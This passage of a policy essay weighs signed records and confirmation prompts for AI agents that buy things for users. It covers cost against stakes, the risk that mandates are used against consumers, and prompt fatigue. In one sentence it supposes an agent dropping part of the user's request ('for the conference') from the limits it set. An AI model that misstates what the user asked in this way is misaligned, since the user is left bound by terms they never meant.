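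Whether the cost is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If one booking in 100 goes wrong and loses $540, records that prevented one in 50 of those losses would be worth about 11 cents per booking. At the same error rate, they would be worth less than one cent for a $30 shirt. That supports detailed records for large or irreversible transactions and simpler ones for small purchases. It would also make sense to exempt people who run their own agents, since they have no customers to protect.

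Records could also make users worse off. When it is unclear exactly what a user agreed to, the user can dispute it. A signed mandate gives the merchant and the provider a document showing the user's approval, and people already tend to blame consumers for terms they did not read. Users who see a record that they approved the mandate with a fingerprint may give up on a good claim.

This is a strong objection to records that contain only the approved limits. If the provider also has to keep the original request, the user can show that they asked for a hotel "for the conference" and that the agent dropped this from the limits. The law can also restrict what a signature excuses, as Warner's draft does by making the agent's duties impossible to waive. A law that required signed records without either protection would probably help companies more than their customers. Still, a hotel that supplied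 exactly what the user approved should be able to use good records to defend itself against someone who has simply changed their mind.

More confirmation steps could also weaken the important ones, because people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. AP2 gives merchants a reason to add prompts, since a purchase is harder to dispute if the user, rather than the agent, approved its final form. If every merchant required the user's final approval, a user who delegated ten errands would approve ten sets of limits and then ten final purchases.

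Legislators can avoid making this worse by requiring approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo. They could also require evidence that a confirmation step works, since Anthropic's experiment with swapped prompts showed that a company can measure this. For example, they could require a provider that relies on a user's approval in a dispute to show how often typical users catch a plainly bad request on the same screen. Some users would resent being tested during their own tasks, so providers could use paid testers, as Anthropic did.
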